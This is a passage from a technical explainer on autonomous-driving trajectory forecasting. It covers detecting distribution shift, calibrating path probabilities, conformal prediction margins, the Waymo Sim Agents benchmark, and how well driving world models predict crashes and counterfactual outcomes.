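The Stuttgart model did as well in Sunnyvale as the model trained there, but the Sunnyvale model's error in Stuttgart was two and a half times the local model's. The Stuttgart data is larger and mixes urban and rural driving more evenly, while much of the Sunnyvale data comes from highways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of country from those of data quantity and road type. Traffic keeps to the right in both places, so this was also a mild test of unfamiliar traffic rules.

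Demmler and colleagues also gave the model speed limits and stop and yield lines, but accuracy didn't improve. They trained and tested those versions on the same mix of places, where a model can learn who has priority from the shape of a junction. Explicit rules might help more where junctions of the same shape have different rules than in training, but they didn't test that.

### How a car could notice a shift

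A car that can't forecast well in an unfamiliar scene should at least detect that the scene is unfamiliar. Researchers often test methods for detecting this on *Shifts* (2021), a dataset of 600,000 scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. The training scenes were recorded in dry weather in places such as Moscow. The shifted test scenes add rain, sleet, snow and two new cities, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan.

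The obvious sign of a shift is a large forecast error, but the car can't measure the error of a forecast until the future arrives. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, get round this by forecasting something that has already happened:

1. They take a trained forecaster and freeze its encoder, so the detector can't affect the car's normal forecasts.
2. They cut the observed track in half. On *Shifts*, each half lasts about two and a half seconds.
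3. They train a new decoder to predict the later half from the earlier one. It outputs several possible paths with probabilities and spreads.
4. On the road, the car already has the later half, so it can compute the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$ at once.
5. The detector computes how strongly the loss would change if the input $h$ to the decoder's last layer changed, and takes the length of that gradient as its score, $S = \lVert \nabla_{h}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}} \rVert$. A high score is supposed to mean an unfamiliar scene.

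The loss is a poor score because it can be the same for a cautious forecast and a confident mistake. In a simplified one-dimensional case, suppose the decoder predicts one position with a spread of 2 metres and is wrong by 1 metre, and predicts another with a spread of 0.5 metres and is wrong by 0.87 metres. The loss is 0.82 both times, but the gradient with respect to the predicted position is 0.25 in the first case and 3.5 in the second. The gradient is larger for confident mistakes, which one would expect from a model given inputs unlike its training data.

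The researchers report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen shifted scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Test | Gradient detector | Best alternative tested |
|---|---|---|
| *Shifts*: new cities and weather | 71.0% | 56.8% |
| Argoverse: right turns left out of training | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Argoverse: left turns left out | 70.3% | 55.2% |
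| Argoverse: faster half of tracks left out | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Simulated merging: crash one second away | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Simulated intersection: crash one second away | 96.1% | 67.9% |
| Simulated roundabout: crash one second away | 95.8% | 91.1% |

Using the loss instead of its gradient gave 51% on *Shifts*. The detector takes 3 to 4 milliseconds, so speed is not an obstacle.

On real recordings, the detector's AUROC is 71%. If familiar and shifted scores followed bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of shifted scenes would also set off the alarm in about 80% of familiar ones. The simulated crashes are much easier to detect, but a warning one second before impact leaves little room to stop. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 15 metres in that second and needs about 14 metres to stop under full braking.

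The Argoverse results also varied between training runs, and shifted scenes often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of what the method assumes. De Vita and colleagues suspect that removing so many tracks stopped the forecaster from training properly. Whatever the cause, engineers would need to know in advance whether a high or a low score indicates a shifted scene before they could use the method in a car.

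### Watching errors over time

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) monitors the forecaster's actual errors, measured after observing what happens. This can catch concept shift, because the errors grow even when the scene looks normal.

One bad forecast proves little. Even on familiar roads, errors alternate between a low and a high level, and in busy urban traffic they switch often. The monitor therefore groups errors into blocks of 50 and computes how far each block's pattern departs from the training pattern. With $D_k$ for that departure and $\zeta$ for the amount expected on familiar roads, it keeps a running total:

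$$W_k = \max(0,\; W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta)$$

The alarm goes off when $W_k$ passes a threshold. With $\zeta = 0.05$, a block with a departure of 0.04 leaves $W_k$ at zero. Repeated departures of 0.15 raise it by 0.10 per block, so with a threshold of 0.35 the alarm goes off after four blocks. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

The monitor's AUROC was 0.93 on motorways, 0.89 in mixed city traffic and 0.84 in dense traffic in Beijing. These figures are better than the gradient detector's, but the shift was artificial. Guo and Su moved recorded tracks by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the forecast error, and did not test a real change of city or weather. The delays they report, about 17 time steps, are hard to convert into seconds because the algorithm, as described, reaches a decision only once every 50 steps.

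AUROC doesn't measure how long a detector takes to raise an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors on reinforcement learning systems, found that the detector with the highest AUROC for one fault took an average of 323 steps to raise its alarm. The fastest took 73, but its AUROC was only 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

Another approach is to train several copies of a forecaster from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This did poorly on *Shifts* in the comparison by De Vita and colleagues, where five copies of one older model had an AUROC of 52.1%, compared with 52.8% for a single copy. Copies trained on the same data can have the same gaps, so they may predict the same wrong path. Running five copies also takes about five times the computation.

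### Adapting on the road

A car could also adjust its model while it drives. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* does this for planners that work directly from sensor data. After each frame, the method slightly changes about 0.1% of the model's parameters to reduce the sum of two losses. The first is low when perception is confident, and the second is the squared distance between the car's current position and the one the planner had predicted. The method cancels any update that doesn't reduce the second loss and limits how far the parameters can drift from their recent average. The adjustment takes about 20 milliseconds.

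Under severe fog, changes in brightness and sensor noise, the method reversed an average of 36% of the loss in planned-path accuracy, 30% of the rise in collisions and 9% of the drop in PDMS. For example, if fog raised a planner's error from 1 metre to 2 metres, a 36% recovery would reduce it to 1.64 metres.

The method may work less well on a car that is driving itself. In these tests the car's true position came from recordings of human drivers, so the method nudged the planner towards good human driving. A self-driving car's position depends on its own plan. If the car accurately carries out a bad plan, the second loss stays small and the plan isn't corrected. The first loss can reward confident mistakes. The model was also reset after each short scene, so slow drift over hours of driving remains untested.

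A trajectory forecaster can use a better signal, the movements of other drivers. These movements show within seconds whether the forecast was right, and they don't simply follow the car's plan.

### What should happen after an alarm?

Wang and colleagues' survey of deployable prediction lists two ways to try to keep the forecast accurate in an unfamiliar scene, which are switching to a different model and blending several models' forecasts. Otherwise the car needs a fallback, such as slowing down, leaving larger gaps or pulling over.

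Switching to a much simpler forecaster would have made forecasts worse in the ControlledShifts tests. On unfamiliar road layouts, the naive model's best path ended 7.7 metres from the true endpoint, compared with 2.9 metres for Wayformer's. It would have been better to keep Wayformer's forecast and drive more cautiously. Nobody has yet tested either detector with a real fallback, which Guo and Su leave to future work.

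Every fallback has a downside when the alarm is false. Hard braking on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision, and a car that stops in its lane blocks the traffic behind it. Needless slowing makes trips longer and the car harder for other drivers to predict. When Guo and Su's monitor was set to catch 95% of shifts, it also raised false alarms on 24% of familiar motorway data, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense traffic. If one scene in a thousand is truly unfamiliar, the 31% rate means about 326 false alarms for every real one. Braking hard at each alarm would then be worthwhile only if responding to one real shift prevented more harm than 326 needless emergency stops caused.

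Even a detector with a low error rate raises frequent false alarms if it checks many times a second. The usual measure is the mean time to false alarm, which *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines as the reciprocal of the false alarm rate. A car that checks ten times a second and is wrong once in a thousand checks has a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. To have one every ten hours, it could be wrong only once in 360,000 checks. With today's detectors, a car should therefore respond to most alarms only by easing off the accelerator or leaving a larger gap, and make an emergency stop only on much stronger evidence.

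## Do predicted probabilities match what happens?

A planner weighs possible futures by their probabilities, so wrong probabilities can lead it to the wrong action even when every predicted path is accurate. A forecaster is calibrated if events it forecasts at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 cars in the next lane a 10% chance of cutting in and 180 of them do, the forecasts should have been 18%.

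Suppose also that braking carries a penalty of 1 unit, for delay and risk from following traffic, and that failing to brake before a cut-in carries a penalty of 8. If the chance of a cut-in is $p$, the expected penalty for not braking is $8p$, so the planner brakes when $p$ is above 12.5%. At a forecast of 10% it never brakes, and the 180 cut-ins bring a total penalty of 1,440 units, compared with 1,000 if it had braked every time. The error does harm because the planner's threshold lies between the forecast of 10% and the actual rate of 18%. With a threshold of 5% or 30%, the planner would have made the same choice with either probability.

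### Sharpness, and two sources of uncertainty

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cars cut in. A forecaster that gives every car a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but the planner never brakes and incurs a penalty of 800 units. Another calibrated forecaster gives 50% to 200 cars, including all 100 that cut in, and 0% to the rest. The planner then brakes 200 times and incurs a penalty of 200 units. Statisticians call the second forecaster sharper because its probabilities are closer to 0% and 100%.

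Some uncertainty comes from behaviour. An oncoming driver may not have decided whether to yield, and no amount of data will reveal the decision. The rest comes from limited training, as when a network meets its first roundabout. Researchers often separate the two with an ensemble of copies trained from different random starting points. If copy $i$ of $M$ predicts a position $\mu_i$ with a spread $\sigma_i$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction, the total variance is

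$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2$$

*Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) attributes the first term to noise in behaviour and the second to the model's own uncertainty. Suppose three copies of the model each have a spread of 2 metres. If all three predict that a car will be 10 metres down the road, the combined spread is 2 metres. If they predict 6, 10 and 14 metres, it is 3.8 metres. The increase comes from disagreement between the copies, which more training data should reduce.

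In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate, partly because all the copies can share the same gaps. In *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025) also cite evidence that estimates of the two tend to rise and fall together.

### How researchers measure calibration

A reliability diagram groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, while the cut-in forecasts above would give a point at 10% across and 18% up. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps. If group $m$ holds $n_m$ of $n$ forecasts, with an average stated probability $\bar p_m$ and an observed frequency $f_m$, then

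$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert f_m - \bar p_m\rvert$$

This average can hide the errors that matter. If we add 9,000 distant cars, each with a forecast of 1%, and 90 of them cut in, the ECE is 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.008. That looks excellent, but the forecasts that determine whether the car brakes are still far too low.

For a forecast with six paths, researchers also have to decide what counts as a path "happening". A common choice is to count the path closest to the one actually taken. But then a forecaster that gives every path a probability of one in six has no calibration error, because exactly one path in six is the closest. This choice also counts the closest path as having happened even if it is ten metres from the actual one.

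The log-likelihood tests the paths, their spreads and their probabilities together. With $p_k$ for the probability of path $k$ and $\mathcal{N}$ for a bell curve around its predicted position at each step $t$, the score is

$$\text{NLL} = -\log \sum_{k} p_k \prod_{t} \mathcal{N}(y_t \mid \mu_k^t, \Sigma_k^t)$$

and lower is better. For one path and one dimension, this comes to $\log\sigma + e^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, where $e$ is the error. If the forecast is wrong by 3 metres, a stated spread of 0.5 metres scores 17.3, a spread of 3 metres scores 1.6, and a spread of 20 metres scores 3.0. The score therefore penalises both false confidence and vagueness, as *FlowATC* (2026) illustrates with forecasts for aircraft. *DD-MDN* (2026) notes that the logarithmic score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets its best average score only by giving the true distribution. Brier-minFDE's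 penalty for a wrong probability stops at 1, but the log-likelihood penalty has no limit. Because it combines accuracy, sharpness and calibration in one number, a better score does not prove better calibration.

### Why path probabilities are often poor

The usual training method explains part of the problem. Most leading forecasters train only the predicted path closest to the recording. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, show that this works much like k-means clustering, which assigns each example to exactly one cluster. This method keeps the paths varied but also splits a single manoeuvre among many of them.

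Suppose an oncoming car has a 60% chance of driving straight on and a 40% chance of turning right. If the network predicts six straight paths and two right-turn paths, and splits each manoeuvre's probability evenly among its paths, each straight path gets 10% and each right-turn path gets 20%. A planner that keeps only the two most probable paths would prepare for a right turn and ignore the more likely manoeuvre. This supports the earlier suspicion that the large probability penalties on Argoverse 2 come partly from near-duplicate paths.

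Wu, Luo and colleagues tested two ways to adjust a model's path probabilities without retraining it. One merges nearby paths and adds up their probabilities. The other recalculates the probabilities by counting each recorded future partly towards every path near it. Both gave better rankings and smaller distance errors than picking the paths with the highest original probabilities.

In *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) put more of the blame on benchmarks. Distance scores reward several paths bunched around the most likely outcome, while Waymo's soft mAP rewards paths that are spread out, so developers tune their models to one or the other. Knoche and colleagues instead trained DONUT on log-likelihood, drew samples from its distribution, and used them to choose the six paths expected to score best on each measure. This gave the best results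 on every measure of Waymo's motion prediction benchmark. These results are indirect evidence of better probabilities, since the choice of paths depends on the distribution being roughly right.

### What the measurements show

*Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) found that path probabilities closely matched how often each path was the best one. On the Argoverse 1 dataset, Marvi and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.04 for the forecaster HiVT and 0.00 for their version of it, which learns how much evidence supports each path. Their version's best path was slightly more accurate, but its probability-weighted final error was 4.33 metres, compared with 4.10 for HiVT. Their version seems to be better calibrated partly because it spreads probability more evenly across paths.

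Good path probabilities don't guarantee a good estimate of collision risk. *CoSel* (2026) describes a simulated driving system that can combine the car's own detections with those of roadside sensors and the shared plans of other vehicles. Its path probabilities had an ECE of about 0.01, but its collision risks had an error of 0.07 to 0.08. With the car's own detections and the roadside sensors, the results were:

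| Predicted collision risk | Observed frequency |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.9% |
| 35% | 24% |
| 65% | 46% |
| 75% | 57% |

The overestimated risks in the middle rows would make a car too cautious, because a planner with a risk limit of 30% would really be accepting about 20%. The error in the top row is more dangerous. With only the car's own detections, 7.1% of the paths rated as having no risk hit another road user. Roadside sensors cut that share by more than half, which suggests that many of these collisions involved road users the car had not detected.

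### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3% become 68%, 19% and 13%. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the best log-likelihood on held-out data. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points out that the outcomes stay in the same order. The correction therefore doesn't change minADE, minFDE or the miss rate when a forecaster outputs a fixed set of paths.

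Temperature scaling with a single temperature can correct general overconfidence but not CoSel's pattern of errors. When the only outcomes are collision and no collision, it never moves a probability across 50%, so it can't turn 65% into 46%, and it leaves a forecast of zero at zero.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each predicted probability with one close to the observed frequency, without ever reversing the order of two forecasts. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) applied it to forecasts of lane changes on German motorways. The ECE fell from 0.056 to 0.022 for the more accurate of its two models and from 0.093 to 0.036 for the other, with little change in accuracy. Before the correction, the more accurate model had a low average error but clearly underestimated how often lane changes happened when it gave them a probability between 20%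 and 40%. The test scenes appear to have contained equal numbers of left changes, right changes and cars staying in lane. Lane changes are much rarer on a real motorway, so their corrected probabilities would be too high there unless they were adjusted for the lower frequency.

Ensembles have a mixed record. Chugh and Dorn (2026) compared an ensemble with dropout, which runs one network many times with random parts switched off, in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*. The ensemble had a lower calibration error than dropout (0.12 against 0.17) and a lower average final error than a single network (1.49 metres against 1.76). But on Argoverse 1, Marvi and colleagues' ensemble had the same ECE as plain HiVT, 0.04. Combining different forecasters is harder. *Motion Forecasting via Model-Based Risk Minimization* (Distelzweig, Kosman and colleagues, 2024)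 found that choosing paths by their predicted probabilities can make the result worse, because one model's paths don't correspond to another's.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It leaves the forecaster alone and measures how large a margin its forecasts need. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) credits the method to Vovk and colleagues. The version most often used, split conformal prediction, works like this for a three-second forecast and a 90% target:

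1. Set aside 99 scenes that the forecaster did not train on.
2. In each scene, measure the distance between the predicted position and the true one.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 2.4 metres.
4. On the road, draw a circle with a radius of 2.4 metres around each three-second forecast, and have the planner stay out of it.

The reasoning assumes only that the new scene is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that all 100 errors are equally likely to occur in any order. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the network doesn't have to be accurate. Ranked from smallest to largest, the new error is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1st to 100th. If it is among the first 90, the road user is inside the circle, so the circle contains the road user at least 90% of the time. In general, with $n$ errors and an allowed miss rate $\delta$,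 the radius is the error with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$. A 99.9% target needs at least 999 errors, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than $n$.

The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 scenes an engineer might have picked. For any one set, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. The guarantee also applies to only one forecast at a time. If a car draws separate 90% circles around three road users whose errors are independent, all three stay inside their circles only 73% of the time.

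Chugh and Dorn divided each error by the network's predicted spread, so that the region grows with the network's uncertainty. With 685 calibration scenes and a 95% target, the regions contained the true position in 95.4% of cases for the ensemble and 95.7% for dropout. The ensemble was the better forecaster, and its regions were about a fifth narrower. For both methods, the calibration error over all confidence levels was still 0.11 afterwards, because getting the size of the 95% region right doesn't correct the regions at other levels, such as 50%.

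A region can have the right coverage and still be too large to be useful. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applied the method to constant-velocity forecasts on nuScenes, where the 90th-percentile error was about 24 metres. A circle of that radius covers a whole junction, so a car that had to stay out of it could not turn left there.

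### Where the guarantee breaks down

Coverage can average 90% and still be poor in dangerous scenes. If one scene in ten is dangerous, coverage of 95% in ordinary scenes and 45% in dangerous ones averages 90%. Forecast errors alternate between a low and a high level, and *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* found that the share at the high level ranged from 5.9% to 42.3% across driving scenes. In a test with simulated robots, *Particle-Based Conformal Prediction for Contact-Aware Uncertainty Calibration in Stratified Configuration Spaces* (2026) found that several methods met a 90% target overall but fell well short of it when the robot was moving freely. Engineers can calibrate each type of scene separately, but they need enough examples of each, and the car has to recognise which type it is in.

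Exchangeability fails when the road differs from the calibration data. In the nuScenes experiment, moving from Boston to Singapore hardly mattered, because the 90th-percentile errors were nearly the same, at 23.9 and 23.7 metres. A constant-velocity forecast doesn't use the map or the traffic rules, so it depends little on the city, whereas some learned planners got much worse after the same move. Calibrating on cars driving straight and testing on turning cars was harder. A version of the method designed for such shifts brought average coverage back to 90.5%.

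Some methods make the region larger in advance. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) explains that if the shift changes the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, using the 95th percentile of the calibration errors still guarantees 90% coverage. If the shift could be as large as 10 points, the method gives no finite region for a 90% target. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies a similar margin to planning around other road users. Both methods require a known limit on the size of the shift, which isn't available when a car enters an unfamiliar city.

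The car's own driving can also cause the shift. Suppose engineers calibrate the circles on drives by a cautious planner that leaves large gaps. The errors are small, so the circles are small, and a planner that uses them drives closer to other cars. The other drivers then brake and swerve more, which makes their movements harder to predict, and the circles are now too small. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) alternates between driving and recalibrating until the circles stop changing. On public roads, the car would have to drive the early rounds with circles that were still wrong.

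### Adjusting the margin while driving

Adaptive conformal inference corrects the margin as it goes. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which applies the method to the errors of a world model, gives the update as

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used to set the current margin, $\lambda$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10% even if the traffic changes unexpectedly.

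That makes it attractive for an unfamiliar city, but the guarantee holds only over the long run. With these settings, the theory limits the gap between the actual and target miss rates to 91 divided by the number of forecasts. After 1,000 forecasts, the gap could still be 9 percentage points. The limit falls below one point after 10,000 forecasts, or about 17 minutes at ten per second. The car can also check a three-second forecast only after three seconds have passed, and the misses can all fall within the same dangerous minute.

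### Probabilities from rollouts

Estimating a probability by counting a world model's rollouts is hard when the event is rare. Suppose that, according to the model, an oncoming car will run a red light in 1 of 1,000 rollouts. A planner that runs 1,000 rollouts has a 37% chance of seeing no such case. It needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. To estimate a probability $p$ with a standard error of a fraction $r$ of its value, it needs

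$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2}$$

rollouts. For $p = 0.001$ and $r = 0.1$, that is about 100,000, for a single candidate path.

SMART, the traffic model that predicts motion tokens, would need over four hours to produce 100,000 eight-second rollouts one after another at 10 milliseconds per step. GAIA-2, the video model, would need 45 million runs of its network. More rollouts also don't correct the model's predicted probability; they only estimate it more precisely. If the true chance of an event is 1 in 1,000 and the model's is 1 in 10,000, more rollouts bring the planner's estimate closer to 1 in 10,000.

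Errors in predicted probabilities can also build up over a rollout. *HopCast* (2025) compared ways of passing uncertainty from one step to the next in learned models of simple physical systems. Drawing a random next state from the predicted distribution generally gave better calibration than carrying forward only the average. Merging an ensemble's predictions into a single bell curve at every step made the predicted ranges too wide.

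### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the main public test of whether rollouts resemble real traffic. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, each time covering every agent present (up to 128).

Waymo then compares the rollouts with the recording on nine measurements. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and their turning equivalents), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision), and two describe the agent's position relative to the road edge. For each agent, the scorer makes a histogram of the simulated values and looks up the probability $q$ that it gives to the recorded value $x_t$ at each moment. The score for one measurement is

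$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(x_t)\right)$$

If the histogram gives the recorded speed a probability of 0.4 at half the moments and 0.1 at the other half, the speed score is 0.2. The final score is a weighted average in which collisions and leaving the road count double.

The histogram doesn't record when each value occurred, so a simulated car isn't penalised for braking a second later than the real one. For the same reason, even an exact copy of the recording scored 0.722 rather than 1 in 2023, and Montali and colleagues treat that score as the practical ceiling. A constant-velocity model scored 0.287 and the best entry 0.645. Varied rollouts from Wayformer scored 11% higher than 32 identical ones, so representing several possible futures raises a model's score.

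A high score still isn't evidence of calibration. Waymo has one recording per scene and tests each measurement separately, so a model could get the speeds and the gaps right but combine them wrongly. An event that appears in none of the 32 rollouts could still have a probability of 9%. The dataset contains few crashes or near misses, and a simulation that never crashes gets the full collision score in every scene where the recording has no collision. Several entrants removed futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this filtering can also remove crashes caused by the ego vehicle, which makes a bad planner look safe.

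Nor does the score rank models by safety. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but a worse collision rate than simulated drivers that had learned mostly by practising against each other. (That score is above the 2023 ceiling because Waymo has since changed the scoring.)

The challenge also leaves out situations that a planner needs to anticipate. The original rules don't let new agents appear, so a pedestrian can't step out from behind a van. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds that Waymo scores only selected agents and favours those that stay visible long enough to measure. Entrants also control the ego vehicle, so the test doesn't show how the simulated traffic would respond to someone else's planner.

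### Can a video model state its own confidence?

Training an ensemble of video models with billions of parameters each takes too much compute for most purposes. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead attached a small network to a video model for robot arms. The network uses the model's internal features to estimate, for each small part of the predicted video, the probability that the error will be below a chosen limit. They trained it with either the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, or cross-entropy. Both are proper scores, which means the network gets the best expected score by predicting the true probability.

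The stated probabilities had low calibration error on held-out robot videos. When the model generated a nonexistent object in the robot's gripper, the confidence map showed low confidence in that area. But confidence correlated only weakly with the size of the error (−0.37 and −0.17 for two versions of the method). In a third version, confidence rose with error because training had included too few large errors, which are the ones a driver would most need to be warned about. Confidence no longer rose with error once the researchers excluded the largest errors.

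Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 runs with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and lighting, and report that the confidence maps still picked out badly predicted areas. Their theoretical guarantee covers only situations like those in the training data.

A driving version would have to estimate the probability of events, such as whether a cyclist has a 1% or a 30% chance of swinging out. Low confidence in the patch that contains the cyclist would indicate only that the picture there may be wrong. As with lidar scores, static surroundings would also dominate the average, so a model could be well calibrated overall and badly wrong about that patch.

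## Can a world model foresee crashes and the results of actions nobody took?

Planners have to compare actions that careful drivers avoid, but driving logs contain almost no examples of their results. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes the planner's problem as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" A log instead records what happened after an action that a driver had good reasons to choose.

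### How careful driving hides danger

A driving log might contain 1,000 moments in which a pedestrian stands at the kerb. In 800 of them the pedestrian is about to cross, and in the other 200 they are waiting for the car to pass. The drivers can tell which from a glance or a raised hand, so they brake for the 800 and drive past the 200, and nobody gets hurt.

A model that receives only tracked boxes can't tell the two groups apart. In its training data, driving on led to a collision in 0 of 200 cases, so it predicts that driving on is safe. A planner that relied on this prediction and never braked would be on course to hit 800 of the next 1,000 pedestrians.

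Let $H$ be what the model observes, $w$ what the driver noticed and the model can't, $a$ the action and $Y$ the outcome. The log provides

$$p(Y \mid H, a) = \sum_w p(Y \mid w, a)\, p(w \mid H, a)$$

but the planner needs

$$p(Y \mid H, \text{do}(a)) = \sum_w p(Y \mid w, a)\, p(w \mid H)$$

where $\text{do}(a)$ means that the car takes the action whatever $w$ is. Among the cars that drove on, the share of walking pedestrians is 0%. Among all the moments, it is 80%. The two formulas agree only when the driver's action carries no information beyond $H$, as Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, explain.

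Richer input solves only part of the problem. A video model might detect the raised hand and use it to predict which pedestrians will walk. But the log still has no example of a car driving on towards a walking pedestrian, so the model has to extrapolate what happens next, and more logs of careful driving won't supply that example.

Choosing the action with the best prediction favours actions that the model overrates, as with Ha and Schmidhuber's game-playing agent. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. If 100 candidate paths are equally good and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the model will overrate the path with the highest prediction by about 25 points on average.

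At the left turn, creeping forward affects what the oncoming driver does, what the ego vehicle can observe and whether it can still stop. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) therefore cautions that giving a model an action as input is not enough to establish how the world would respond to an action nobody took.

### What would have happened in this particular drive?

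Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for a question about one recorded drive. Suppose a car pulled out of a side street just after the ego vehicle passed a junction. A crash investigator may want to know what would have happened if the ego vehicle had accelerated. The answer has to include the car from the side street, because it was there in the recorded drive.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator, where they could replay the same events with a different ego action. They gave the video models Vista and DrivingWorld the start of each of 186 drives and an altered ego path. On a scale from 0 (the event is missing) to 1 (the video reproduces it), Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31. When the researchers copied evidence from the rest of the recording into the new view, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67.

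The low scores matter for investigating crashes, but they don't show that the models plan badly. In the side-street scenes, the opening frames don't reveal that a car will pull out, and a planner doesn't have the rest of the recording. A good forecast for planning would show the car pulling out in some samples and staying put in others. The test also covers only one second, and the other cars follow fixed scripts, so it doesn't measure how they react.

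### A hundred crashes, half a second away

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests whether models can predict an imminent crash. Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that ended safely. Ordinary driving data includes dangerous moments, but nearly all of them end safely.

The researchers took 100 dashcam videos in which the car carrying the camera crashed. They gave each model one frame and the car's recorded path, with no information about where other road users would go. They also ran the models on clips in which nothing went wrong.

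| Share of generated videos with a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 crash scenes, starting 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| 50 routine clips from the same accident dataset | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| 100 routine clips from nuScenes | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

GEM is another open video model, and the neutral world model is the researchers' own. With 100 scenes, its true rate is plausibly between 78% and 91%, so chance can't explain the gap.

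The researchers also sorted how the generated videos avoided the crash. For both Vista and GEM, the ego vehicle most often left the path it was supposed to follow, for example by slowing down or stopping. Also commonly, the other vehicle matched the ego vehicle's speed or the whole scene froze, so the gap never closed. These two patterns account for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes. In the other videos without a crash, the other road user changed its movement or vanished. In one recording, a van crosses the ego vehicle's path and the two collide. The van disappears in Vista's video, while the ego vehicle stops in GEM's.

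When a world model fails to predict a crash, the most common reason is that the ego vehicle does not follow the commanded path. Part of the gap may therefore come from poor control of the ego vehicle rather than a bias toward safe outcomes.

### Training on accidents

The neutral world model starts from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. The researchers trained it on 7,700 clips from nuScenes and 7,939 from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 show a crash. The researchers repeated clips of turns five times because most driving is straight. After this repetition, crashes made up 41% of the training examples.

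They also changed the loss. An ordinary video loss counts every part of the picture equally, so a pedestrian who fills 1% of the frame has little influence on training. The new loss gives extra weight to the areas inside boxes drawn around road users:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \sum_i W_i\,(\hat z_i - z_i)^2, \qquad W_i = 1 + q\,\bar A_i$$

Here $z_i$ is one number in the compressed video, $\hat z_i$ is the model's estimate of it, and $\lambda$ depends on the amount of noise. $\bar A_i$ is large where there is a box, and $q$ is 1 when the training clip supplies boxes and 0 otherwise. Because every weight is at least 1, the model still has to estimate the background accurately.

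To test the loss, the researchers prescribed where a vehicle or pedestrian should go and measured how closely the video followed. The box-guided loss improved the match, most of all for pedestrians. They didn't use the crash scenes for this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 86% comes from the loss and how much from the accident videos.

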